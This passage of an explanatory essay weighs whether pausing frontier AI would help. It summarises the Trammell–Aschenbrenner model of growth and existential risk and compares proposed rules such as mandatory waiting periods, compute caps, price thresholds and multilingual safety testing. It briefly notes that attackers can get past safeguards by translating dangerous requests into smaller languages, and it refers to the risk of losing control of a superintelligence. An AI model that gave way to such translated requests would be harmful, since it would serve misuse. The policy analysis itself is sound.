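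Prices fall partly because developers can train a small, cheap model on the answers of a large, expensive one, and each frontier advance gives them a better model to copy. But prices also fall because of better chips, more efficient software and competition, all of which could continue during a halt. Companies might even move more of their researchers to efficiency work. The price data cannot separate these causes, so they do not show how much a halt would slow the fall.

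Cheaper models would also do little for people who lack a phone, a data plan or electricity. Lower prices matter most for agents that work for hours.

### A model of growth and catastrophe

Economists have studied a more general version of this question, which is whether slower technological progress would make humanity more likely to survive. The best-known model is by Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who now runs an investment firm focused on AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with the hazard rate, the chance per year that people cause their own extinction or an equally permanent disaster. In their main model it is

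h = k × A^α × x^β

where

- h is the hazard rate,
- A is the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume,
- x is the share of that amount it does consume, after giving up the rest for safety,
- α is how strongly better technology raises the danger,
- β is how strongly giving up consumption lowers it,
- k is a constant.

They illustrate the model with α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and society still consumes all it can, the danger doubles. If society instead gives up half of its potential consumption, the danger falls to a quarter of that, which is half its original level. Society then consumes as much as it did before technology doubled.

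Richer societies choose to give up more consumption for safety because an extra dollar means less to people who already have a lot. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that doubling someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth about a third as much to them. Richer people also have more to lose if everybody dies. A society therefore adopts dangerous technologies as they arrive while it is poor and starts spending on safety once it is rich, so the hazard rate first rises and then falls. If extra consumption loses its value too slowly, the hazard rate does not fall fast enough and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

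The chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the hazard rate added up over all future time. At a constant 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. Stopping growth while the hazard rate is still above zero therefore makes catastrophe almost certain eventually, whereas faster growth lowers the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. In their simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

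All of this concerns state risk, the danger of living with technologies that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from developing new ones. If each new technology brings a fixed chance of disaster, developing it sooner doesn't change the total risk. If developing several at once is more dangerous than developing them in turn, going faster raises the total unless society responds by taking more precautions. If transition risk is the only kind, the safest course is never to develop anything new. The danger of losing control of a first superintelligence seems to be mostly transition risk.

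Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, combine the two risks and conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. A passage quoted in the business blog *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate may still have a limit if faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous.

The case for speed depends on two large assumptions. One is that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that helps people make pathogens may well reduce risk more than any general change of pace. They also count bans on risky processes as sacrifices society can make for safety. In their model, a ban on frontier AI alone could therefore be one of the safety measures richer societies become more willing to adopt.

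The other assumption is that someone chooses the best safety policy for society as a whole. In a forum discussion of the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter named Carl objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that safety spending may come too late if powerful AI acquires fixed values before people recognise the danger.

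Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safeguards improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. Humanity may survive if technology grows slowly enough to keep the total risk finite, but if it grows too fast, the safeguards never catch up and catastrophe is certain. This is close to the argument that societies need time to adapt, and it is probably the model's best support for waiting.

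### Would it help to spread wealth first?

In the model, greater wealth leads to more spending on safety. This does not show that poor countries should become rich before anyone builds more dangerous AI, because the model has only one decision-maker and no division between rich and poor. In reality, the companies and governments that decide how carefully to build frontier AI are mostly in the United States and China. A higher income in Malawi would help Malawians protect themselves, but it would hardly change how much a laboratory in California spends on safety.

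Wealth could matter more if it gave poorer countries more influence over an agreement, or if many of them became able to build dangerous systems themselves. In the second case, their willingness to pay for safety would affect everyone.

In the model, waiting also adds risk from dangers that already exist, about one percentage point over ten years if the hazard rate stayed at 0.1% a year. The wait would be worthwhile if it let researchers cut the danger of the next step from, say, 10% to 8%. That benefit would come from the research, regardless of how many people gained access to older AI.

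### Rules that fall short of a halt

Amodei's second essay proposes five principles for legislation that would tie frontier development to safeguards. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and outsiders would test the model. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block training or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help develop later ones.

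Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it is too short. His group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company continued it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver has to stop. Six generations of models with a 14-day wait each would add only twelve weeks.

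The length of a delay matters less than whether safeguards improve during it. A fixed number of days is easy to check, but a company could spend them doing nothing useful. A rule that requires proof of safety makes companies work on safety, but someone has to judge the proof. Lifland thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable because people know so little about measuring these risks. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

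Lawmakers could add a condition about access, but the number of users would be a bad measure. A developer cannot supply the electricity that people in countries such as Chad would need to use AI, and a government could stop a foreign rival by keeping its own citizens offline. Companies could also inflate the count by persuading millions of people to ask a chatbot one question.

Price would work better, because developers have some control over it. A rule might allow the next step only once the abilities of the last one cost a tenth of their original price. At the rate Epoch AI measured, that would take at most about two years. Regulators would have to stop companies from launching at an inflated price and then cutting it. This rule too would need an international agreement, because two years is still far longer than the American lead over China.

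Requiring developers to test safeguards in many languages would cause much less delay than waiting for existing AI to spread. An attacker anywhere can exploit a model's weaker safeguards in smaller languages by translating a request. If a developer had to show that its model refuses dangerous requests in Hausa and Burmese as reliably as in English, speakers of those languages would get a safer product and everyone else would be better protected from misuse.
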